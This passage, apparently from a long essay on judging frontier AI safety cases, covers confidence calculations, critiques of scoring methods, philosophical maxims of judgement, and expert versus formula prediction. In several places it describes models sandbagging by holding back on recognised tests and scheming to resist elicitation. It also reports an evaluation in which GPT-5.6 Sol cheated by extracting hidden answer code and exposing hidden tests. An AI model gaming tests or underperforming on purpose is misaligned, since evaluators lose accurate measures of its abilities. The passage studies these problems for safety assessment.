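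All these figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the tests resemble real use. If the 100 tasks were ten groups of near-copies, and the model always succeeded at all or none of the tasks in a group, the testers would effectively have only ten attempts, and the bound would rise from 3% to 26%. More attempts would not fix a mismatch with real use, because even 30,000 failures would show only that the model is bad at the kind of task tested.

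### Combining the premises

Most premises in a safety case are not supported by test statistics, so reviewers have to estimate their confidence in each and then combine the estimates. Suppose an argument needs ten premises, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the premises are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If no two of them could be false together, the ten 5% chances of being false add up to 50%, so the chance that all ten are true is 50%. If one hidden mistake would make all ten false, and nothing else could make any of them false, the chance that all ten are true is 95%.

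The answer lies between 50% and 95% whatever the dependence. Mathematicians call these limits Fréchet bounds. Barrett and colleagues call the lower one the "sum of doubts" and list it among the methods that assume independence, but it holds without that assumption.

The calculation estimates how confident we can be that every premise is true. A low score, like a confirmed defeater, is a reason to doubt the argument, but it is only weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

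The answer varies even more if the supporting claims can relate to the main claim in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate the results for three supporting claims, held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the claims support the main claim | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they depend on each other | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
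| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the second and third once the earlier ones are true | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | Take the average | 85% |
| All are reasons for the same claim, and share the same doubts | Take the highest | 90% |
| All are reasons for the same claim, and their doubts are independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

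A program can do any of these calculations, but somebody has to choose the right row. For example, averaging makes sense if the three parts are operating conditions and only one will apply on a given day. If the system has to survive all three, the average is far too high.

The same choice arises for line 3 of the four-line argument, which states that elicitation was good enough to reveal the ability. Suppose two teams try to elicit the model's best performance, and a reviewer is 80% confident that each team did enough. If the teams' mistakes would be unrelated, the reviewer can be 96% confident that at least one team did enough. If the main worry is that the model holds back whenever it recognises a test, the second team's work adds little, and the reviewer's confidence should stay close to 80%.

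### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents dependence explicitly in a diagram. Each node is something uncertain, and each arrow runs from one node to another that depends on it. The analyst gives every node a table of probabilities, and a program uses Bayes's rule to work out the consequences.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that commercial pressure distorted the testing. If it did, lines 2 and 3 each have an independent 50% chance of being true. If it did not, both are certainly true. Each line then has a 90% probability, and multiplying these would give an 81% probability that both are true. The network gives 85%, because the same pressure could make both lines false. If a reviewer then discovers that line 2 is false, pressure must have distorted the testing, so the network lowers confidence in line 3 from 90% to 50%.

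Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such networks where claims depend on each other in complicated ways. But the safety case does not record these dependencies, so a program cannot derive the network from it. Their example models software tests in which the method of judging the results may be faulty. They report that incorrect software would pass about 33% of the time, but the probabilities they print give about 14%. The calculation gives 33% only if one entry is about 86% instead of the printed 30%.

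The slip does no harm, since they say the probabilities were "plucked from the air" to illustrate the method. It shows that any reader can repeat a fixed calculation and find a mismatch, which is a strength. It also shows a weakness, since 33% looks as plausible on the page as 14%.

### Dempster-Shafer belief functions

Dempster-Shafer theory lets a reviewer leave some belief uncommitted. For example, a reviewer might assign 60% to "the model cannot do this" and 10% to "it can", and leave 30% uncommitted. Belief that the model cannot do it is then 60%, and the plausibility of that claim is 90%, which is 100% minus the 10% belief that it can. A reviewer who knows nothing can leave all 100% uncommitted instead of splitting it between the two possibilities.

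Combining several reviewers' beliefs is difficult. Dempster's rule multiplies them, discards the combinations that contradict each other, and scales up what remains to 100%. Suppose one reviewer is 99% sure that a model failed its tests because of faulty software, and another is 99% sure that the cause was bad prompts. Each gives the remaining 1% to the model being unable to do the tasks. If both treat the explanations as mutually exclusive, inability is the only one they both allow, so the rule makes it certain, although both reviewers thought it very unlikely. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised the original example of this kind, about two doctors.

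Defenders can answer that nobody should apply the rule to two reviewers who contradict each other so flatly, because at least one of them is unreliable. Others have proposed different rules. Bloomfield and Rushby take the number of rival rules as a sign that the details are unsettled, and they prefer ordinary probability.

### Testing the methods themselves

All these methods produce numbers, but that does not show the numbers are any good. Graydon and Holloway (2016) looked for evidence that they are in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Their NASA report, also published as a journal article in 2017, covers twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five of the techniques use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar, and one uses a weighted average.

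For each technique, they first tried to reproduce the inventors' own example. They then changed the example to see whether the technique would give an absurd answer, keeping the original weights and rules where possible to avoid accusations of misusing it. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. Two of the others had no example they could reproduce, and the third's example gave them no suitable basis for a counterexample.

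One Dempster-Shafer technique scored an argument that a system's 21 hazards were under control at 0.80. When Graydon and Holloway supposed that the evidence about one hazard was strongly unfavourable, the score fell only to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards masked the bad. They then relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.08.

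A Bayesian network gave an equally odd result: when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. Another technique rates a record of hazards partly on whether a different person checked it and whether there is information on the staff's competence. A record made by one engineer and checked by another could therefore get top marks even if both had a long and well-documented history of incompetence.

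Graydon and Holloway found little evidence in favour of the techniques. One team had tried its method on 31 Master's students, but had used the same data to set up the method and to assess it. Another had asked 21 safety experts whether its approach would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral, but this measures only what the experts expected. Most of the techniques also need probabilities or weights from expert judgement, and nobody had identified a trustworthy source for these.

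A counterexample doesn't show how often a technique goes wrong, and a method that fails in strange cases might still beat unaided reviewers on ordinary ones. Graydon and Holloway accept this, but say it would take experiments or historical studies to show that a method does better. They suggest checking whether different people get similar results with the same technique, and whether systems with higher confidence scores have fewer accidents. The first check is not enough by itself, since a technique that always gave "medium confidence" would pass it.

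Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the counterexamples do not affect Assurance 2.0, because its users calculate confidence only after they have judged the argument sound. Reviewers would reject the argument with one badly supported hazard before calculating confidence. They would also include their confidence that the list of hazards is complete as a multiplier, so a drop in that confidence would lower the result in proportion. On relabelling, Bloomfield and Rushby say that a well-made argument divides naturally into parts, and that reviewers would adjust their confidence if someone divided it differently.

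This is a good defence of Assurance 2.0 as a whole, but it leaves much less hope for a fixed procedure, because people now prevent the absurd results by deciding which claims are true enough to count and which divisions are natural. Bloomfield and Rushby also answer the counterexamples with further calculations rather than the experiments that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

They do not want the number to settle the matter anyway. In slides for NCC Group (2024), Bloomfield wrote that the probabilities are meant to "explore assessments and tradeoffs, not deliver verdict". In his model statement, the evaluator refers to the case and other relevant documents, then writes "I judge the proposed system to be", followed by a verdict such as adequately safe or unsafe. A calculation can still show which premise contributes the most doubt, or whether another month of testing would be worthwhile.

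### Numbers for a frontier AI case

Barrett and colleagues tried the calculations on a small part of the cyber template, which they had filled out with invented details. The main claim was that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days of the attack. That claim rested on three narrower ones: monitoring would detect the attack within a day, staff would revise the safety case within five days, and the company would shut the system down within one more day. Including the side-claims, seven parts of the fragment needed a probability.

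Barrett and colleagues chose illustrative confidence figures for the parts of the argument, such as 60% for the evidence about detection. Multiplying these figures gave about 20% confidence in the overall claim, and adding up the doubts instead gave zero. To reach 95% overall, every part would need about 99.3%. The full safety case is much larger, and they doubt that anyone could justify such high figures for claims about what attackers and executives will do.

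Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use. But when they looked for a better method for this example, they found that multiplication is exactly right, because each stage depends on the success of the one before. Anyone who accepts the illustrative figures should therefore expect the shutdown plan to work only about one time in five. A developer could respond by improving detection, which has the lowest figure.

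Barrett and colleagues also looked for a repeatable way to get the input figures. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, told to play roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities matched how often events happened more closely than the site's own forecasts did.

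The researchers then asked the panel how likely eight of the template's defeaters were to hold up. It put seven of them between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the worry that models might scheme and resist attempts to draw out their abilities. Ten repeat runs gave similar answers, but that is weak evidence of accuracy because copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. Success on general forecasting questions also may not carry over to doubts about AI testing. The panel is close to a fixed procedure for producing probabilities, but these results don't show that the probabilities are accurate.

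People who work with safety cases seem wary of such figures. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Barrett and colleagues themselves found credible numbers very hard to get, but thought that trying to produce them improved the safety case because it makes people look closely at each part.

### Three results from one set of tests

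In June 2026, an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much a figure can depend on one scoring decision. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, set out to measure the model's "50% time horizon". According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, testers give a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then calculate the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

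GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that specified the expected answer. In others, it submitted work containing code that would reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. It calculated the model's result in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
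|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The interval for the standard rule does not include either of the other two estimates. Such an interval accounts for chance variation in the test results, but not for the choice of scoring rule. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, with 95% confidence of between 5 and 40" would not know that scoring the same attempts another way gives more than 270 hours.

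Much of this followed a fixed procedure. The tasks and the standard rule existed beforehand, and once someone had labelled each attempt as a success, a failure or a cheat, a program could calculate the estimate and the interval. Anyone with the same labels would get the same numbers.

METR's conclusion was a judgement. It could have applied its standard rule and reported 11.3 hours, which Transformer describes as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Instead it said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. No rule fixed how much weight to give the scores or the trend. Another evaluator might have decided that the measurement was too poor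 to support any conclusion.

METR explained its reasons, so readers can disagree with them. It also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

How to score cheating also depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants to know whether a model can write good software has reason to count a stolen answer as a failure. But line 1 of the four-line argument concerns an ability to cause harm, and an attacker would not care whether the model broke the rules. A model that finds a hole in the test software has shown some skill at finding holes in software, even if it never attempted the task. A developer who reports that its model failed all 100 tasks would therefore have to say how many of those failures were cheating and how the model cheated.

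## How maxims guide judgement

METR's evaluators had no rule for weighing OpenAI's test scores against the long-term trend, but they weren't guessing. People who have to decide without a rule often rely on maxims such as "drive to the conditions". Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that using a maxim would take skill however precisely it was stated, though a sceptic might regard a maxim as a rule that nobody has yet made precise.

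### Polanyi on rules and skill

Polanyi calls the rules of an art "maxims" in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), in a passage quoted in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020). He says they help only people who can fit them into their practical knowledge of the art, and that they cannot replace that knowledge.

*The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives the example of a cyclist who starts to tip over. The cyclist has to steer towards the side of the fall, in a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of lean. This formula is precise, but it doesn't help a cyclist keep their balance. Polanyi also imagines a person who memorises a driving manual without having seen a car. That person still has to find the parts the manual describes, try out the operations, and practise until they no longer attend to the text. Polanyi calls knowledge that people have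 but cannot put into words "tacit", and concludes that all explicit knowledge depends on it.

Polanyi also found no firm rules in science for verifying or refuting a proposed solution. In a remark in Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, he explains that refutation is difficult because experience presents only *apparent* contradictions, and no strict rule separates these from actual ones. Suppose a tester reruns the hundred tasks and the model solves task 57. That seems to contradict the claim that it fails them all, but the answer may have leaked onto the internet, or the scoring script may be faulty. A reviewer can investigate both explanations, though nobody could have listed every possible explanation in advance.

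Polanyi based his theory on perception, such as how people recognise a face without being able to say how they do it. In *Gestalt Epistemology*, Preston (2022) argues that this model fits some of the problems Polanyi applied it to better than others, and that Polanyi was wrong to find one pattern in them all. Safety review gives good reason to share that doubt, because a reviewer who rejects line 2 of the four-line argument can usually name the skill that the tasks leave out, whereas a cyclist can't say how she balances. The reviewer may have needed years of experience to notice the gap, but other people can check it once it is written down.

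### Kant's regress

Immanuel Kant gave a more general argument for judgement in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). To use a rule, someone has to decide whether the case at hand falls under it. If that decision always required another rule, applying that rule would require yet another, and nobody could ever apply any rule. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot learn from instructions. He observed that a doctor, a judge or a statesman may know many excellent rules and still misapply them.

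The argument refutes the idea that applying a rule always means following another rule. People do apply rules, so at some point they must do it without consulting a further one. But the argument doesn't show that only human judgement can end the regress. A vending machine needs no second rule to accept only coins of a certain size and weight, because its slot is built to reject the others. Machines can even use the knowledge that Polanyi attributes to cyclists. Ghostrider, a riderless motorcycle built for a desert race in 2004, balanced by measuring its lean and steering into the fall. A computer can likewise check whether line 4 follows from lines 1 to 3 without understanding the lines.

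The vending machine will also accept a metal washer of the right size and weight. Ghostrider toppled over at the start of its race because its builder had forgotten to switch on the stabilising program. In a safety review, before a program has anything to check, somebody has to decide that a stolen answer counts as a failure, or that "can" means the same thing in two places. A developer could pass such decisions to another program, such as a language model that labels each attempt, but somebody would then have to decide whether to trust the labels.

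Kant's regress therefore shows that people who use a fixed procedure must exercise judgement somewhere, at least when they choose the procedure and decide what goes into it. It leaves open whether a machine can run the check once the inputs are fixed, and how much judgement the check needs. Someone might spend an afternoon deciding how to score a capture-the-flag task, after which a script can score thousands of attempts.

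### Kuhn's five values

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Thomas Kuhn lists five characteristics of a good scientific theory. It should be accurate, consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful in suggesting new research. He thought all scientists share these criteria but can apply them differently without making a mistake, because each criterion is imprecise and the criteria often conflict.

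His main example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, with the earth at the centre, and that of Copernicus, with the sun there. Accuracy did not favour Copernicus until Johannes Kepler revised the theory, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, since the physics of the time explained falling stones and water pumps by assuming that the earth stands still. Whether simplicity favoured Copernicus depended on how it was measured. Predicting a planet's position on a given night took about as much calculation in either system, but to explain the general pattern of its motion, such as why it sometimes seems to go backwards, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two.

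Even a single criterion, such as accuracy, can support either of two rival theories. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory accounted for why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. A chemist who wanted the more accurate theory had to decide which of these facts mattered more.

Kuhn concluded that the criteria are values that influence a choice, not rules that determine it. Milavec (1993), in *If I Join Forces With Mr. Kuhn*, quotes him as saying that there is "no neutral algorithm for theory-choice". In *Scientific Rationality*, Carl Hempel contrasts this view with Carnap's attempt to find precise general rules for appraising hypotheses, a search that Kuhn considered misguided. Polanyi had a similar list of what makes a scientific result valuable, and Jacobs notes in *Michael Polanyi and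 Thomas Kuhn* that neither man thought such criteria could dictate a scientist's choice.

Kuhn also thought that disagreement was useful to science. If every scientist dropped an old theory at the same moment, nobody would be left to develop it in case the new one failed. Two groups of astronomers could work on rival systems for decades, but a safety regulator has to approve a model or refuse it, usually within weeks. A staged release to a few users only delays the full decision. Differences of judgement can therefore do harm in a safety review that they didn't do in astronomy.

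### Using all the evidence, and testing severely

One maxim for writing and reviewing safety cases is to use all the relevant evidence, which Carnap also required of anyone who applied his logic. Suppose the developer in the four-line argument ran 130 tasks and then dropped 30, including four at which the model had succeeded. Line 1 is still true of the remaining 100, but under this maxim the developer has to report the four successes or show that they are irrelevant, perhaps because the dropped tasks contained their own answers. A fixed rule to report everything would remove the need to judge relevance, but the reviewer would then receive millions of lines of test logs.

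The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed another maxim, that a claim gains support only from a severe test, meaning a test it would probably have failed if it were false. The hundred tasks may be a severe test for one possible error and useless for detecting another. The table assumes independent attempts, as before.

| How "the model cannot do this" might be false | Chance that the 100 tasks would reveal it |
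|---|---|
| It succeeds at 5% of such tasks | 99.4% |
| It succeeds at 1% of them | 63% |
| It succeeds at 0.1% of them | 10% |
| It could succeed often, but holds back whenever it recognises a test, and recognises all of these | 0% |

A program can calculate the right-hand column, but somebody has to think of the rows.

The developer could respond by testing the elicitation itself. It could train a copy of the model to have a harmless skill and hide it, then give the copy to the elicitation team without telling them what to look for. A team with weak methods would probably miss the hidden skill, so finding it would be evidence for line 3. Reviewers would still have to judge whether concealment that engineers trained into a model resembles concealment that might arise by itself.

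### Eliminating reasons for doubt

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, turned the search for defeaters into a method called eliminative argumentation. Their example is the belief that a light will come on when someone flips the switch. A person becomes more confident by ruling out reasons it might not, such as a dead bulb, a power cut or a disconnected switch.

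They divide defeaters by what each one challenges. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false. For the four-line argument, it might be an outside researcher's report of seeing the model carry out one of the attacks. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, for instance that the model's web browser crashed during twelve of the tests. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim, for instance that none of the hundred tasks involves moving between computers inside a network, although a real attack would. Reviewers can use this division to check the claim, the evidence and the inference, but it gives them no way to tell when they have checked thoroughly enough.

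Goodenough and his colleagues record progress as a pair of numbers, writing 3|5 when reviewers have identified five defeaters and eliminated three. They rightly don't treat this as a probability. A careless reviewer who thought of one trivial doubt and dismissed it would record 1|1, while a thorough one might record 17|20. If the careless reviewer then noticed a serious problem, the record would drop to 1|2, even though the review had improved. The numbers are useful to someone who also reads the list of doubts and knows which ones matter.

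### As far as is reasonably practicable

The British legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable also works as a maxim. The usual reading of the phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed by a fall of rock. Lord Justice Asquith said that the risk must be weighed against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and that an employer who didn't prevent it had to show that these were grossly disproportionate to the risk.

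ONR applies the same test using its *Safety Assessment Principles*, published in 2014 and revised in 2020. They are written for inspectors and mostly use the word "should". According to the principles, a safety case should be accurate, objective and complete for its purpose, and should make clear where it is optimistic or uncertain. ONR wants inspectors to look for an overall balance of safety, and doesn't expect a plant to satisfy every principle separately. Even the numerical targets leave room for judgement. For the yearly risk that accidents at a site will kill a particular person living nearby, the upper level is one in 10,000 and the lower level is one in a million. Inspectors expect operators to get below the upper level, and need not press for improvements below the lower one. Between the two levels, they have to decide whether the operator has done enough.

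In the four-line argument, the maxim mainly applies to how much more testing to do. Suppose another month of elicitation would cost $2 million and delay the release. The developer could not refuse merely because the cost seems somewhat greater than the benefit. If the possible harm is an attack on a power grid, another month looks reasonable, and perhaps a second does too. At some point the extra effort would become grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but nobody can calculate when without an estimate of the risk, which frontier developers lack.

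This maxim also differs from the other three in that it concerns when to stop testing. A developer who shows that another month of testing isn't worth the cost has given a reason to stop, but no further reason to believe that the model lacks the ability.

### Grice's maxims for safety claims

Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, recommend a further set of maxims, for explaining safety claims to other people. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed them for ordinary conversation:

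- **Quantity:** give as much information as the listener needs, and no more.
- **Quality:** say only what you believe and have adequate evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

Kaas and Habli consider relevance the most important maxim, because patients, doctors and regulators need different explanations of the same system. Their example is an AI system that predicts when a hospital patient can safely come off a ventilator. In an imagined exchange, a regulator asks whether using age, gender and ethnicity as inputs will bias the predictions. The developer answers that these inputs have almost no effect on the predictions. When the regulator asks whether the system would behave differently without them, the developer admits that nobody has trained such a version, and adds that removing the inputs might not help.

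The maxim of quantity is a further reason to state the number of attempts and the budget for each in line 1 of the four-line argument. Line 3 breaks the maxim of quality if the developer has only assumed that its elicitation was good enough.

But relevance is hard to judge from outside a subject. In another exchange, a doctor asks which features the ventilator system relies on. Kaas and Habli suggest that the developer need not explain that the answer comes from averages over the whole training set. That detail could be vital to a regulator worried about bias, because a feature with almost no effect on average might have a large effect on a small group of patients.

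A bigger limitation is that Kaas and Habli assume the safety claim is true and rate an exchange by how efficiently it persuades the listener. A false claim can also be relevant, clear and brief. In their exchange between a doctor and a patient, the doctor offers reassurance by saying that the system's predictions match her own clinical judgement. The patient may find that persuasive, but a system that always agreed with the doctor would not catch her mistakes. Grice's maxims help a reviewer understand what a developer is claiming, but the reviewer still needs the other maxims to find out whether it is true.

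### A conflict between two maxims

More independent lines of evidence usually make a case stronger. For safety systems that depend on software, ONR expects the operator to show both that the software was well made and that independent checks support confidence in it. A safety case should also be short enough for a reviewer to follow. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire in the air, killing fourteen people, criticised safety cases for excessive length and impenetrable detail.

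Suppose the developer has a 30-page case based on the hundred tasks and could add three more lines of evidence. Its own team has run another 200 tasks. A trial has compared how novices do in a simulated attack with and without the model. An outside team has spent a month trying to bring out the ability through extra training. The model did not show the ability or help the novices in any of these. Adding all three would bring the case to 240 pages, and the reviewers have ten working days.

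The strength of the evidence depends on whether one mistake could spoil several lines of it, so counting the lines isn't enough. The same team ran the 200 extra tasks with the same prompts, so if poor prompts hid the ability the first time, they probably did so again. The novice trial bears on line 2 because it could reveal that the tasks had missed something, and the outside team's work bears on line 3. Brevity helps because reviewers are more likely to find the mistakes in a short case, not because a short case is more likely to be true. So the developer shouldn't leave out anything that could change the verdict, though it can move material to where it won't get in the way.

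A reasoned resolution might leave a record like this one.

| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Decision | Keep the main argument to 60 pages |
| Included | The 100 tasks, the novice trial and the outside team's training |
| Moved to an appendix | The 200 extra tasks, which the model also failed. They share a team and prompts with the first 100, so they add little |
| Remaining doubt | All of this evidence would miss an ability that stayed hidden even after extra training |
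| Disagreement | One engineer wanted the extra tasks in the main argument, because 15 of them test a skill that the first 100 do not |
| What would reopen the decision | A success on any task, or news that the outside team reused the developer's prompts |

Another competent developer might have sided with the engineer. But a reviewer who reads the record can go straight to those 15 tasks and question the decision without first working out why the developer made it.

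With more options and more maxims, even a majority vote among the maxims can fail to produce a winner. Suppose there are three drafts of a case, A, B and C. From best to worst, they rank A, B, C on severity of testing; B, C, A on brevity; and C, A, B on completeness of evidence. A beats B on two of the three maxims, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so every draft loses to another.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is not limited to majority voting. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of rankings into one overall ranking while meeting three conditions. If every ranking puts A above B, the overall ranking must too. The overall order of A and B must depend only on how the separate rankings order those two. No single voter's ranking may always prevail. The philosopher Samir Okasha applied the theorem to Kuhn's criteria, treating each as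 a voter, and argued that the criteria cannot determine a choice of theory. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* bases a reply to Okasha on what Kuhn wrote about the subjective side of theory choice.

Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only the *order* of the options, but reviewers can also consider the size of the differences between them. A reviewer who knows that draft A's tests are far more severe than the others', while B is only two pages shorter, can reasonably choose A, but someone has to decide how much each difference matters. Sankey believes that good methods are reliable ways of reaching the truth, but agrees in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science* that people still need judgement to decide which norms are relevant and how much weight each deserves.

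### Whether maxims can justify any verdict

If someone has to decide how much weight each maxim gets, a reviewer could choose the weights to suit a verdict already reached. Citing accepted maxims, a reviewer who wants to approve a model can argue that further tests would be grossly disproportionate, while one who wants to refuse it can always think of another defeater or ask for a more severe test. Honest reviewers may also disagree, and a company whose model they refuse could fairly complain that other reviewers would have passed it.

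The philosopher Imre Lakatos made a similar charge against Kuhn, accusing him of reducing the choice of theories to "mob psychology". Norton makes the point by comparing science to a cult in course notes for the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011* (2011). A cult with an elaborate body of doctrine may also have stable shared values that are vague and sometimes conflict, and its members may argue about them at length. Everything in Kuhn's account would be true of the cult, so the account doesn't explain why science is so much better at finding things out. Kuhn never explained why any of his criteria lead towards truth, though Norton thinks he could have done so for at least some of them. For example, a theory that contradicts itself cannot be true.

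Two of the assurance maxims easily pass Norton's test. Severe tests matter because a result that would have occurred whether or not a claim was true cannot help anyone decide if it is. Developers also need to report unfavourable results, since leaving them out can make almost any model look harmless. But having a good reason to follow a maxim does not settle how to apply it.

Defenders of judgement reply that institutions can limit how much verdicts vary. If reviewers have to publish their reasons, a reviewer who accepts a month of elicitation for one model but demands six for another has to point to a relevant difference. Precedent makes such comparisons possible. Courts and inspectors have had more than seventy years to work out what Asquith's scales mean for particular precautions, so an operator today can often predict what an inspector will consider reasonable. Outsiders can also challenge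 a verdict by raising doubts that neither the developer nor the reviewers had considered.

In the four-line case, these safeguards would rule out some verdicts. No reviewer could openly defend line 1 after the model had solved a task in a valid test, or defend line 3 while ignoring evidence that a token limit had hidden the ability. But the safeguards would not settle whether the outside team's month of work was enough. Two reviewers might agree on every recorded fact and still disagree about this, and the decision could depend on it if the rest of the case is sound. Kaas and Habli hope to keep such disputes apart from the facts by deciding beforehand what counts as "safe enough", but they accept that two people may still read the same evidence differently when judging whether a system meets that standard.

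Each safeguard also has a weakness. Reviewers can decide on instinct and write the reasons afterwards. Precedents from older models may contain assumptions that no longer hold, such as Goemans and colleagues' 2024 view that models were very unlikely to underperform on purpose. Outsiders need access to the model and the test logs, which the developer controls. They may also have learned the trade from the same people as the reviewers. Gulick records Polanyi's view that apprentices absorb rules their masters don't know they follow, and apprentices could absorb blind spots in the same way.

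Norton's cult could also have a written doctrine, precedents and fierce internal critics, but nothing that happens in the world could prove it wrong. The reply is therefore strongest where reviewers later learn whether their verdicts were right, such as from experiments with deliberately hidden skills or from records of what people did with a model after its release. It is weaker for rare catastrophes, because reviewers might approve model after model on poor reasoning and see nothing go wrong for years.

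## The track record of fixed procedures and expert judgement

Reviewers who never find out whether their verdicts were right have no track record, however long they have worked. In fields where outcomes do become known, psychologists have compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. This research is the best support for fixed procedures, but only some of the conditions it was done under hold for frontier AI.

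### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared people's predictions with those of simple statistical models. In most of them, clinical psychologists predicted something about individual people, such as how well a student would do or whether a patient would become violent. According to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), the models were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information that the psychologists had.

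Meehl thought one reason was that the psychologists neglected base rates. Suppose 5 patients in 100 become violent, and those patients are five times as likely as the others to give an alarming interview. Only about 21% of the patients who give an alarming interview will then become violent, but a psychologist who thinks only about the interview is likely to guess much higher.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a much larger review, found the same pattern across 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical methods had a consistent but modest advantage, and were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better than the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally, so the choice of method would have mattered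 little. The mechanical methods kept their advantage even over more experienced experts, and experts did relatively worse when the information included interviews.

Experts lose much of their accuracy through inconsistency. Kahneman and Klein report that people who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians use personality test profiles to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he found the weights on the 11 test scales that best reproduced that clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it copied.

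A formula that imitates a clinician can be more accurate than the clinician because it leaves out the random variation in the clinician's scores. Suppose the steady part of the scores has a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, where 1 is perfect, and random variation makes up a third of the variance in the scores. The correlation between the clinician's actual scores and the truth is then 0.5 × √(2/3), or about 0.41. The formula also leaves out any insight that doesn't fit a weighted sum, so Goldberg's clinicians presumably lost more accuracy to random variation than they gained from such insight.

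Safety reviewers may be just as inconsistent. The two reviewers in Greenwell's study missed different fallacies, though this compares two people, not one person on two days. A regulator could try Goldberg's method on its own inspectors, because he fitted his formulas to clinicians' verdicts and didn't need the true diagnoses. But there are not yet hundreds of comparable frontier safety cases to fit a formula to. Without outcomes, nobody could tell whether the formula had removed the inspectors' inconsistency or merely preserved a mistake they all made.

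Meehl himself accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula predicts from a professor's past habits that he will go to the cinema on Friday, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Frontier AI may have many such exceptions, because each new model can differ from earlier ones in ways that no formula includes. But a reviewer who overrules the formula for every small oddity will soon be relying on unaided judgement again.

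### What a track record requires

Meehl's formulas worked on repeated cases with known, consistently measured cues and recorded outcomes. Expert intuition needs much the same conditions. Daniel Kahneman, who documented errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions, expected to disagree when they began writing together. But both concluded that intuition is skilled only if the situation offers valid cues and the person has had a chance to learn them.

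Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test was positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then built a training programme for new nurses from them. So people can sometimes turn part of skilled judgement into explicit guidance, but somebody has to have the skill first.

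Stockbrokers don't meet the first condition, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have affected it. Doctors can fail to meet the second if their feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues. His predictions came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so spread the disease himself.

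In most professions, expert judgement is more reliable on some questions than on others. Auditors, for instance, may be reliable on accounts receivable but much less so on signs of fraud. An AI safety review also contains several kinds of question, and people can learn more from experience about some than about others.

| Question | Repeated cases | Known cues | Recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
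| Will the model succeed at another task from the same set? | Thousands of attempts | Results on earlier tasks | Available at once |
| Could a better team bring out more ability? | A few for each model | Some, such as scores that are still rising | Available if another team tries |
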